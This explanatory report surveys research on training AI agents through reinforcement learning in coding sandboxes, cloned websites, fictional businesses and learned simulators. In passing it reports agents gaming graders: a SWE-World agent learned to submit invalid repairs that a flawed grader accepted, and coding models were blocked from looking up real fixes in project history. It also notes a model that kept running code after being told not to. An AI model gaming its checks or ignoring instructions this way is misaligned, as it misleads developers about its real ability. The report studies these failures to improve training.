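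Greenblatt suggests that money has not closed the gap because spending ten times as much on environments would not quickly produce ten times as many good ones, whereas a large industry already exists to sell companies more compute. In that sense, tasks and graders are scarcer than interaction, although he expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute.

Google's proposed deal with Mechanize shows what a large developer would consider paying for people who can build simulated environments for AI agents. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the deal under discussion was worth more than $1.5 billion. Investors had valued the company at $500 million earlier that year. Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology non-exclusively. Dina describes the graders as Mechanize's real product.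 *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that Google wanted to improve its coding agents, which were widely thought to be worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

Google has since completed the deal, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu and more than a dozen engineers have moved to Google DeepMind, and Mechanize continues under a new chief executive. Sina gives the $1.5 billion that was under discussion but no final price. All three articles rely on Business Insider's reporting, so they are not independent sources. At $2,000 each, $1.5 billion would buy 750,000 tasks, but Google also had competitive reasons to want the team, so the price is a poor guide to what environments are worth in general. The Information doubts that startups of this kind have any lasting advantage.

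### Whether better environments would cause a jump

Greenblatt argued in September 2025 that further improvement in RL environments would keep AI progress on its existing trend, not make it much faster. In his view, companies had already been buying better environments, and these purchases probably drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. A company that shifted more effort into environments would also have to take it from other work that was nearly as useful.

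Greenblatt argues more broadly that steady trends in AI consist of many advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. He counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale and, less certainly, the large-scale pretraining that began with GPT-1. The trend was already fast. If it were naively extended, AI systems would complete half of all self-contained, easily checked, month-long software tasks within three years.

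Greenblatt based this argument on the regularity of past progress and had no direct measurements of how much environments contributed. He acknowledged that companies might not yet have got much value from good environments, in which case progress would speed up, but he saw little public evidence for this.

He took more seriously the possibility of AI systems building environments for one another, which could accelerate progress. He expected this to happen gradually, because models would be useful assistants to human task builders well before they could do the job alone. He guessed that an engineer needs a few days to create a good new class of environments, so a model would have to complete tasks of at least 24 hours about 80% of the time. Models that reliable could turn compute into new tasks, and the supply of tasks would depend much less on how many contractors a company can supervise.

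## Training experiments in code, browsers and office software

Researchers measure what practice in software adds to a model already trained on text by testing the model before and after it practises. Coding suits these experiments because a project's own tests can grade the model's work.

### From a bug report to a training task

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes when adding one year to 29 February. A developer fixes the bug and adds a test for that date. If the project is public, anyone can now get most of what a training task needs: a description of the problem, the code from before the fix, and a test for checking other fixes.

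*GLM-5* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University turn such reports into practice tasks for their model of the same name. Hand-written rules and a language model first filter out poor reports. A program then works out how to install the project, builds it in a container and finds the commands that run its tests. Because projects print test results in different formats, a language model writes a small function to read each format.

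The new test for 29 February fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, while the tests for ordinary dates pass on both. The grader runs all of these tests and accepts a repair only if the 29 February test now passes and the ordinary-date tests still pass. A test may depend on something the user never mentioned, such as the name of a function, so the developers add such requirements to the instruction.

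They used this method to build more than 10,000 environments from thousands of projects in nine programming languages. They also used about 10 million pairs of reports and fixes as ordinary training text, roughly a thousand times as many as they turned into environments.

Language models also write new tasks for GLM-5 to practise on. For command-line work, one model drafts ideas, an agent turns them into containers with tests, and another agent looks for errors and exploitable shortcuts. More than 90% of the containers build correctly, although a container that builds correctly can still contain a poor task. This process is an early form of the automated task-building that Greenblatt thought could accelerate progress.

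In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model with 32 billion parameters. For each update, they ran four rollouts on each of 32 tasks. In a rollout, the model reads and edits files and runs commands for up to 150 turns or 90 minutes. The grader scores the rollout 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

Early in training, about 20% of rollouts hit a limit before the model submitted anything, often because it kept writing and rewriting its own tests. About 24% of these unfinished rollouts already contained a correct repair. Because every unfinished rollout scored zero, the average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. Song and colleagues solved this by grading whatever repair existed when a rollout hit the limit and giving half credit if it was correct.

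Take four rollouts of the calendar task. One submits a correct repair and scores 1, one hits the turn limit with a correct repair and scores 0.5, and two fail. Song and colleagues weight each rollout by the difference between its score and the average of the other three:

submitted repair: 1 − (0.5 + 0 + 0)/3 ≈ +0.83

unsubmitted repair: 0.5 − (1 + 0 + 0)/3 ≈ +0.17

each failure: 0 − (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = −0.50

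The algorithm then updates the model with these weights, as in GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation. Song and colleagues dropped that step because it makes a task's influence depend on its difficulty. They also blocked the commands that show a project's history, where the model could look up the real fix instead of working one out.

### Keeping the sandboxes running

How much practice a developer gets from its computers depends partly on the sandboxes. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. With ordinary containers, the average rollout took about 355 seconds, including about 90 seconds to prepare the environment. Each exchange with the environment took about a quarter of a second. Most of the time went on setup and on the model writing its next command.

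Yuan and colleagues replaced the containers with private folders that share one installation of Python. Preparation time fell to 24 seconds and the average rollout time to 253 seconds. Storage for 50,000 tasks fell from 295 gigabytes to 13.5 gigabytes, and models trained this way scored about as well as those trained with containers. Projects that need special system software still require containers.

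The RL run covered 1,600 tasks with eight rollouts each, or 12,800 attempts. Running them one at a time in containers would take about 53 days. Running 128 sandboxes at once would split the work into 100 batches, which at average speed would take about 10 hours in containers and 7 in the lighter sandboxes.

A batch takes as long as its slowest rollout, and the other processors sit idle while it finishes. GLM-5's training system avoids this by generating rollouts and training the model on separate chips. Finished rollouts go to the trainer as soon as there are enough of them, and the trainer regularly sends back an updated model. The system handles more than 1,000 rollouts at a time. A long rollout may start under one version of the model and finish under another, so the system discards rollouts that began under a version that is too old.

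Sandboxes also crash, and if a crash counted as a failed attempt, the model would learn to avoid whatever it happened to be doing at the time. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project that trained a model to paint watercolours by writing code. When the program that displayed the paintings timed out, the attempt scored zero, as if the painting were bad, so the developer changed the code to exclude such attempts. Song and colleagues, the GLM-5 team, and Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, also exclude them. Du and colleagues set separate time limits for the stages of a rollout as well, so that one stuck sandbox does not hold up the rest.

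### Scores before and after practice

The coding experiments all use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. Song and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which scored 6.2%. They first trained it to imitate successful rollouts by two stronger models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, which raised its score to 57.8%. RL then raised it to 61.4%. The 6.2% was measured with a different harness, the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, and this may account for some of the first increase.

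Imitation therefore contributed far more than RL. Qwen had no influence on the recordings, but they existed only because the two teachers had worked in live sandboxes and received the results of their tests. GLM-4.5, the predecessor of one of the teachers, had also trained on the outcomes of its own attempts. Once one model has gained experience, other models can evidently learn much of it from recordings.

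The gains from RL alone are smaller but consistent:

| Model and setting | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 5.8% | 9.2% | 3.4 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.0% | 11.8% | 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.6% | 33.4% | 5.8 | Song and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8% | 61.4% | 3.6 | Song and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in OpenHands | 64.0% | 70.4% | 6.4 | Du and colleagues |
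| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% | 5.8 | Du and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% | 9.4 | Du and colleagues |

The first four models had learned from recordings before RL began. A gain of 3.6 points is 18 more tasks out of 500, which could partly be luck, but all seven comparisons show a gain. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the scores in the three harnesses were 6.8 points apart before training and 3.8 points apart afterwards, so part of the gain probably came from the model getting used to its tools.

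These runs are small, so the table may understate how much a large developer gains from RL. Yuan and colleagues used 12,800 rollouts, about a hundredth of the number NVIDIA disclosed for Nemotron 3 Super. GLM-5 scored about 20% higher on average than the previous version across eight benchmarks, but its developers also changed the model's size, design and training text, so the improvement can't be credited to RL alone.

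### What running the code adds

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, measured more directly how much running code helps. They gave models the same issues twice, once with a working environment and once with permission only to read and edit files. MiniMax-M2.5 solved 69.5% of SWE-bench Verified without running code and 80.2% when it could run it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 56.9% and 71.3%.

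A model can therefore repair most of these bugs by working out from the text what the program will do. This counts against Sutton's claim that language models can predict only what a person would say, at least for code. Running the program still removed about a third of the failures for both models. Ludwig and colleagues mention that race conditions, bugs that depend on the order in which parts of a program happen to run, are hard to find just by reading.

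The comparison may understate the value of running code, because the projects are public and a model may have seen some of the real fixes in its training text. It could also overstate that value if models accustomed to running tests do badly when they can't. When Ludwig and colleagues told another model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, not to run code, it tried to anyway in about 35% of its rollouts.

They then used rollouts from that model, the teacher, to train smaller student models. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 57.5% after training on 300,000 rollouts in which the teacher had only read and edited files, and 62.2% after further training on 13,000 in which the teacher could run the code. A student trained only on the 13,000 scored 55.7%. On a second benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the student trained on both sets scored 44.1% and the other scored 30.8%, although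 all the rollouts were in Python.

In this experiment, the recordings without real test results provided breadth, and a much smaller number with real test results added a few points to the score. This is useful to developers because many projects are hard to build in a container. Only 13,500 of the roughly 180,000 tasks that Ludwig and colleagues collected came with a working container.

### Recovering from mistakes

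Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, looked for the source of the gains from RL. They placed a small Qwen model and its RL-trained version in identical situations and compared their next actions. They used a multi-turn coding task, in which unit tests scored each version of the code, and FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a frozen lake without falling into a hole. In FrozenLake, the researchers could calculate the value of every move.

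The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of the FrozenLake ones. On average, its single steps were no better than the untrained model's. But when the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the comparison, the trained model did better in 67.3% of the coding situations and 65.7% of the FrozenLake ones. When both models continued from the same coding error, the trained one finished the task 38.5% of the time and the untrained one 22.9%.

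This agrees with the theory of compounding errors. RL trains a model in the situations its own mistakes create, and in these experiments the improvement came in those situations.

The advantage depends on having enough turns to recover from mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns, it shrank, and on some tasks the untrained model did better. During training on the coding task, the score for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the score for single steps fell by 0.097. A sandbox lets a model undo most mistakes, so it can earn a high score by repairing them instead of avoiding them. Zhu and colleagues warn that this habit is risky where actions can't be undone, as can happen with payments or databases. Varying the number of turns during training reduced the problem. Accurate scores for each move in FrozenLake also reduced it, but most real tasks have no such scores.

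### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If RL only improves reliability, no amount of practice can take the model beyond the abilities it learned from passive data.

The dispute turns on a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

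pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@64 of 47%. In practice, researchers run *n* attempts, count the *c* successes, and work out how often a random selection of *k* attempts would include at least one of them:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With *k* = 1 the measure shows reliability. With a large *k* it shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all.

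Suppose a model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 5% of the time. After RL, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 12.5% to 45%, but its average pass@64 falls from about 98% to 50%. The trained model is much more useful if it gets one attempt, but the untrained model can solve more problems given 64 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started the dispute by reporting a similar pattern, in which RL often raised pass@1 but the original models solved as many problems or more when given many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains this by arguing that standard RL can't learn from the problems that need a new approach, because a task on which every rollout fails produces no update. The model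 also concentrates on the methods it already uses most and loses some rare ones that used to work.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. That drop would be consistent with solving 19 problems out of 30 instead of 20. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is also sceptical, and concludes that RL changes the model's final outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

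RL can change surprisingly few of a model's token choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), researchers had a model without RL training write solutions to mathematics problems, but substituted the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. Making the model without RL training favour its likeliest answers more strongly did not reliably produce the gain. RL had evidently changed some of the model's decisions, as well as any effect it had on confidence in the decisions it would have made anyway.

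All of this concerns problems that a model solves without tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that agents differ because they can use one result to decide what to look up next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first identify the director, and repeating that first search many times won't reveal the nationality. The researchers therefore vary both the number of attempts and the number of turns in each attempt.

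One experiment compared RL with imitation by training two copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the same 200 questions. The models were then tested on 100 new questions that required one search to build on another, with 64 attempts per question. The RL model solved five questions that the original model never solved, and failed one that the original had solved. The imitation-trained model gained three and lost seven. The RL model solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model never solved, and the reverse was true of one.

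The comparison with the original model is weak evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the RL model solved three that the original model had not and failed three that it had, so a few results seem to change even on problems outside the training. Also, a question that the original model solves once in a thousand attempts would usually look impossible because the model would fail all 64 attempts.

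The nine-to-one split is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. But Zhai and colleagues built the imitator's examples from annotations that showed which paragraphs held the answer. The examples may therefore have resembled the recordings of the expert who already knew which box held the prize, and examples that showed better searching might have taught the imitator more.

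Zhu and colleagues found a similar advantage for RL on four interactive benchmarks. Given enough turns, the trained model outperformed the untrained one no matter how many attempts both made. The untrained model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's individual actions, but it was much less likely to produce a whole successful sequence of them.

On long tasks, the distinction between reliability and ability matters less. Suppose a task has 50 points at which a wrong turn ruins it unless the agent recovers. If the agent gets through each point 80% of the time, it completes the task about once in 70,000 attempts, and its pass@64 is about 0.1%. If RL raises that rate to 95%, the agent completes the task 7.7% of the time, and its pass@64 is over 99%. The agent could already get through any single point before training, but now it can finish a task that was practically out of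 reach.

Even if RL only strengthens rare successes, it may extend a model's abilities in stages. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* sorts problems into those the model can already solve, those it solves only after many attempts, and those it never solves, and argues that training in a suitable order can move the boundaries between these groups. Someone would still have to supply tasks of graded difficulty.

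### Browsers and office software

Live websites are harder to practise on than code because they do not reset and their owners often block agents. The Information reports that when OpenAI and Google released agents that could shop for users, many websites blocked them as bots. Amazon demanded that the AI company Perplexity stop letting users send assistants to Amazon's site, as Peers describes in *Perplexity Takes On Amazon*. Live sites also give a training program no reliable signal that the agent has done what it was told, as ScatterAI notes in *Real websites will get your agent banned* (2026).

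Cloned websites avoid most of these problems. ScatterAI describes a system called VeriEnv, in which a language model writes a working copy of a website. The grader can check inside the copy for the right booking, so it doesn't need another model to judge whether the final screen looks correct.

Companies may object when a training site copies their own too closely. In the summer of 2025, lawyers for United Airlines found a near-perfect replica of the airline's website, including its name and logo, and demanded its removal. The small company that had built the replica to train agents renamed it "Fly Unified", according to The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025).

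A clone also lacks any real-world events that its builders didn't think to include. On a real airline site, someone else may buy the last seat while the agent is comparing prices, the bank may question the payment, and the page may look different next month.

The wording of a task can matter as much as the software. Turing, a company that builds training environments, created Calendar Gym to test whether agents can schedule meetings with only a limited view of other people's calendars. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions included each calendar's exact identifier, and about 40% when they described the calendars in ordinary language. Human assistants mostly get instructions in ordinary language. If developers write only precise tasks because they are easier to grade, their agents won't get practice at working out what someone means.

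Calendar Gym runs on OpenEnv, a common interface for environments. OpenEnv lets a training program start an attempt, send actions, and receive observations and scores in the same way whether the task involves a calendar or a word game. The Calendar Gym result is a test score, so it does not show how much practice would help.

Zhu and colleagues compared a model before and after RL on two tasks close to office work: writing database queries and calling software tools over several turns. The trained model did better on both when it had enough turns. The method may have worked there too because databases and tools of this kind, like code, return clear results.

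Documents are harder to grade. The GLM-5 team built an environment in which the model makes presentation slides as web pages, and a program renders them and checks the layout. The program can detect text that runs off the edge of a slide, but it can't judge whether the presentation would convince a client.

Some companies now build fictional businesses for agents to work in, according to a report in The Atlantic summarised by the American radio station WOWO. The company Turing created Cirrus Sleep, an imaginary pillow manufacturer with financial records, performance reviews, internal emails and office gossip. Its fictional employees have salaries and personal lives, and often suffer from burnout. Another environment contains a wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 invented documents, including a death certificate. Companies hire former lawyers, bankers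 and management consultants to create these scenarios.

Environments like these can give an agent practice at finding the one important email among hundreds, or at noticing that two documents contradict each other. But the employees of Cirrus Sleep are invented, so if an agent annoys one of them, the reaction is based on what the scenario's writers expected, and a real colleague might react differently.

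## Training inside simulators that are themselves learned

A learned simulator is trained on recordings of what happened when people or other agents acted, and it generates new experience for an agent to practise on. If this works, passive data can supply some of the interactive experience it seems to lack. Sutton developed an early version of this idea, called Dyna, around 1990.

### The training loop

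In an online shop, for example, each recording contains the pages an agent saw, the buttons it clicked, and whether it bought the right item. The simulator learns from many such recordings to predict the next page and the score from the current page and the click. The agent then practises on these predictions. It chooses a click, the simulator predicts the next page, and this repeats until the run ends with a predicted score, which RL uses like a real one. The researchers then test the agent in the real shop.

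The agent can try clicks that nobody made in the recordings, but the predictions are least reliable there.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without letting it play the game during training. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to gather materials, make successively better tools and dig up a diamond.

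The training data were 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors. All of it had action labels (a record of every key press and mouse movement) and notes of events such as making a tool. The simulator first learned to predict the next video frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions. The agent then learned to imitate the players, while another part of the model learned to predict rewards. Finally, the agent practised by RL on play generated by the simulator.

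Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world, and gave it a fixed sequence of intermediate goals. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of the games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven games. An imitation-only agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, got no further than the iron pickaxe, which it made in 11% of games. Dreamer 4 succeeded more often and worked faster after imagined practice than before it, with the largest gains on the hardest items.

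Dreamer 4's predecessor, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned without human recordings, from 100 million steps of its own play, or about 1,400 hours. Every copy that the researchers trained found diamonds, although it had simplified commands for making tools. Dreamer 4 needed more hours of play, but people had already played them. Learning from existing recordings matters for a robot, which could break things while it is still learning.

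Hafner and colleagues also tested the simulator alone with most of the action labels removed. With labels on only 100 hours of video, it kept 85% or 100% of the benefit of full labels, depending on the measure of image accuracy. Web video has no action labels, so this result suggests that simulators could learn from much more of it. The researchers did not train the diamond agent this way.

### Text simulators for web agents

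*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DreamGym, in which an 8-billion-parameter language model predicts each web page as a short text description. Before each prediction, the program looks up similar recorded steps, and the model reasons about what the agent's action would do. The model also writes variations on tasks that the agent solves about half the time, because the agent learns most from those through RL.

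They trained three small language models on WebShop, an imitation online shop; ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text; and WebArena, a group of working website copies. These are the average success rates in the original environments for agents trained with GRPO:

| Training | Agent's real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment only | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
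| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| DreamGym, then original environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

DreamGym's figure of zero real steps excludes the data used to train its simulator, which came from 3,600 recorded runs of WebShop, 4,800 of WebArena and 5,200 of ALFWorld. At about ten steps per run, that is 36,000 to 52,000 real steps for each environment. Even with those steps included, DreamGym used 35% to 55% fewer real steps than ordinary training. The reduction grows if more agents use the same simulator, as all three models did here.

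The paper's text gives DreamGym a success rate above 30% on WebArena, but its results table gives 9.1% to 14.5%. The agents that trained in the original environment were also at a disadvantage, because Chen and colleagues could run only four sessions at once and some attempts crashed or received the wrong score. The comparison shows that a simulator can help when the real environment is hard to run, but not that simulated steps are better than real ones.

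### Predicting what code will do

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces running programs with a model's predictions. The agent still reads and edits real files, but when it tries to run a program, a language model predicts what the program would print. When the agent submits a repair, a second model predicts the test results and marks the repair as passing or failing. Both models learned from recordings of agents running code in real containers. Once trained, they also work for projects that are hard to install, and the researchers collected 16,600 tasks from 3,763 projects without building a container for any of them.

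Sun and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the same model that Song and colleagues trained in real containers for *SWE-Master*. Imitating a stronger agent that worked in the simulator raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 52.0%, and RL in the simulator raised it to 55.0%. The corresponding scores with real containers were 57.8% and 61.4%, though the two projects also used different training data. In a closer comparison, Sun and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 5,700 recordings made in containers, and it scored 51.4%. Another copy, trained on 5,700 recordings made in the simulator, scored 52.2%.

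The simulator was a poorer substitute when an agent needed to find out what its code did. MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of the tasks with real program output and 60.2% with predicted output, a loss of 8.2 points. A later version, MiniMax-M2.5, lost 10.7 points when Ludwig and colleagues did not let it run code at all. The versions and tools differ, but predicted output seems to have recovered little of the benefit of running the code.

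The simulator's input also included the real fix, which the agent could not see and which made prediction easier. The simulator would not have that information for a bug that nobody has fixed.

### Generated 3D worlds

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a 3D scene from a text description and update it as the user moves. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that no game engine runs in the background. DeepMind also develops SIMA, an agent that plays video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse.

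*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) started with a small Gemini model that completed only 3.2% of the game tasks, even after the researchers refined its instructions. The larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. These results support the critics' view that text and images alone do not teach a model to act. After training on recordings of people playing, followed by RL in the games, the small model came close to human performance. Most of that training data was still passive, but it showed people's actions.

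The agent then practised in urban scenes in worlds generated by Genie 3. One Gemini model set tasks, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and another scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The agent's scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised.

Genie also generated the test scenes, and Gemini did the scoring, so this experiment does not show that the agent would do better on a real street or in a real forest. The agent's real interaction came earlier, from the human players and its own practice in the games.

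DeepMind released a research preview of Genie 4 in October 2026. Its scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3's, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. An experienced player needs 20 minutes to find a diamond in Minecraft. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, DeepMind has used Genie 4 to rehearse robot tasks and suggests it could train agents such as SIMA, but details can still drift in longer runs.

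### How errors accumulate

Suppose a simulator predicts each step correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance of a run of 50 steps without any error is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

For a 90% chance of a run without errors, the simulator would need to be right on 99.8% of steps. For an even chance over the 24,000 actions that lead to a diamond, it could make only about one error in 35,000 steps.

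Many errors do no harm. Sun and colleagues point out that an agent can usually cope with a small mistake in a program's predicted output, because it keeps investigating. But one error often leads to others, because the simulator bases its next prediction on its own faulty output. Hafner and colleagues had a person try to build a wall inside Oasis, an earlier simulator of Minecraft. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis added large structures that the player hadn't built.

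Chen and colleagues give a worst-case bound. The difference between an agent's expected total reward in the simulator and in the real environment is at most

ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γ*R*ε_P / (1 − γ)²

where ε_R is the largest error in any predicted reward, ε_P is the largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, and *R* is the highest possible reward per step. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.98, the agent in effect looks about 50 steps ahead.

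If the rewards are exact, *R* = 1 and ε_P = 0.02, the bound is 98. The agent can't earn more than 1 / (1 − 0.98) = 50, so the bound guarantees nothing. To keep the difference below 5, ε_P would have to be about 0.001. Like the classic bound on imitation, this bound has a similar squared term and describes the worst case. Chen and colleagues say that both errors can be very small in practice, but they checked their simulator by having GPT-4o rate 100 runs for qualities such as consistency, which measures neither error.

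### How agents exploit the errors

RL makes the problem worse because it reinforces whatever scores well, even when the score is high only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task and all of them fail. A correct grader gives them equal scores, so GRPO changes nothing. If a learned grader wrongly passes one, that attempt gets a weight of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. A single false pass therefore has a large effect on tasks the agent can't yet do.

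Sun and colleagues trained an agent with a grader that gave its verdict without reasoning first. After about 20 training steps, the agent's attempts became much shorter because it had learned to submit invalid repairs that the grader accepted. Training was stable with a grader that first reasoned about the tests. In a comparison on a small training set, reasoning raised the grader's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

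Even the final version of that grader made many errors. Its accuracy figures imply that in a typical 100 attempts, it accepted 42 of the roughly 55 correct repairs and 12 of the roughly 45 incorrect ones. RL with this grader still raised the agent's real score by 3 points, so a simulator can be useful despite such errors if the agent does not find an easy way to exploit them.

### Reducing the damage

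One remedy is to keep imagined runs short. At 98% accuracy per step, a run of ten steps has an 82% chance of containing no error. Dreamer 4 starts each imagined run from a recorded moment instead of the beginning of the game, and it estimates the reward that would come after the run ends. It also penalises the agent for moving too far from the players' recorded behaviour. The penalty keeps the agent in situations where the simulator has data, but makes it harder for the agent to discover a very different strategy.

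Hafner and colleagues also withhold the agent's goal from the simulator. Otherwise the simulator might predict a diamond because the agent is looking for one, much as the model with the two boxes predicted a prize wherever it looked. They train the simulator on ordinary play because training it only on selected successes would make its predictions too optimistic.

Real data help at several stages. When Chen and colleagues stopped DreamGym from looking up similar recorded steps, one agent's success rate on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 59.2%. Practice in the original environment corrects errors more directly. On average, 5,000 real steps after simulated training raised success rates by about 8 points on both WebShop and ALFWorld, but did not raise them on WebArena. Dreamer 4's predecessor kept playing the real game throughout training and used the results to update its simulator.

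### New combinations and new facts

A learned simulator can combine parts of its training data in ways that nobody recorded. Hafner and colleagues tested this with the Nether and the End, two regions of Minecraft that look very different from the main world. They trained a simulator on video of all three regions but provided action labels only for the main world. In the other two regions, it still achieved 76% to 80% of the benefit of full labels. It had learned what the actions do in the main world and what the other regions look like, and could combine the two. But a simulator trained without any video of the Nether made poor predictions there.

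Practice on such combinations can teach an agent something useful, just as a chess player can find a new strategy without learning any new rules. The simulator may also contain facts that the agent hasn't learned. DreamGym's language model, for example, had learned about shops and websites from text written by people long before it was given any recordings of WebShop.

An agent can't learn a fact by practicing more in a simulator if that fact is missing from all of the simulator's data. For example, a simulator trained on the server logs that left out the load would predict that 84% of jobs finish on the fast setting. Running a million simulated jobs would only make an agent more confident in that figure, and it would have to run real jobs to find the mistake.

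## Tests of whether practice in one environment carries over to another

If agents improved only at the tasks they practise, developers would need an environment for every job, and they often can't build one in fields with little data. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner asks how much improvement in automatically graded fields will carry over to other tasks, and expects the answer to largely determine how far AI advances in the next couple of years.

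When an agent practises on a copy of one airline's website, its skill might carry over to new tasks in the same environment, such as a booking with an extra stop. It might also carry over to new environments of the same kind, such as a hotel's website, or to a different kind of activity, such as repairing code. Liu, Guan and colleagues point out in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) that much of the published evidence that RL generalises comes from tests close to the training tasks.

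### New tasks in the same environment

Practice usually helps with new tasks in the same environment. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 100 games drawn as grids of text symbols. Its average score on new instances of the same games rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1.

In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), researchers trained small models to answer questions by searching a fictional world, then tested them in newly generated worlds that shared no facts with any training data. The models did about as well there as in their training world, even when the new world was ten times as large. They could not have remembered the answers, so they must have learned something about how to search.

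### New environments of the same kind

The largest model in these experiments is Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with about a trillion parameters. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained it by RL on 1,700 expert-written coding and command-line tasks. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data.

The model improved on all six outside benchmarks tested. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 difficult software issues, and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, where tasks involve building whole new features. On SWE-Marathon, where a task might take experts up to 400 hours, it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one.

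Before this training, most failures on DeepSWE were near-misses, and the median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. Mehta and colleagues think the model mainly learned better ways of finishing work. In one task, it had to write a program that unpacks compressed files, on a machine with no existing program to check its work against. The trained model first wrote a compressor to make its own test files, although none of its 1,700 practice tasks involved compressors.

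In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), researchers sorted about 3,500 command-line tasks into eight fields and trained copies of Qwen3-8B on eight, six, four or two of the fields. The starting model solved 32.3% of about 300 held-out tasks. The copy trained on all eight fields solved 53.9%, and the copy trained only on debugging and systems tasks solved 49.2%.

The two-field copy gained an average of 17.2 points in the six fields it never practised, compared with 21.8 for the copy that practised everything. It therefore achieved about four fifths of the improvement without any RL practice in those fields. It also had only about 800 training tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

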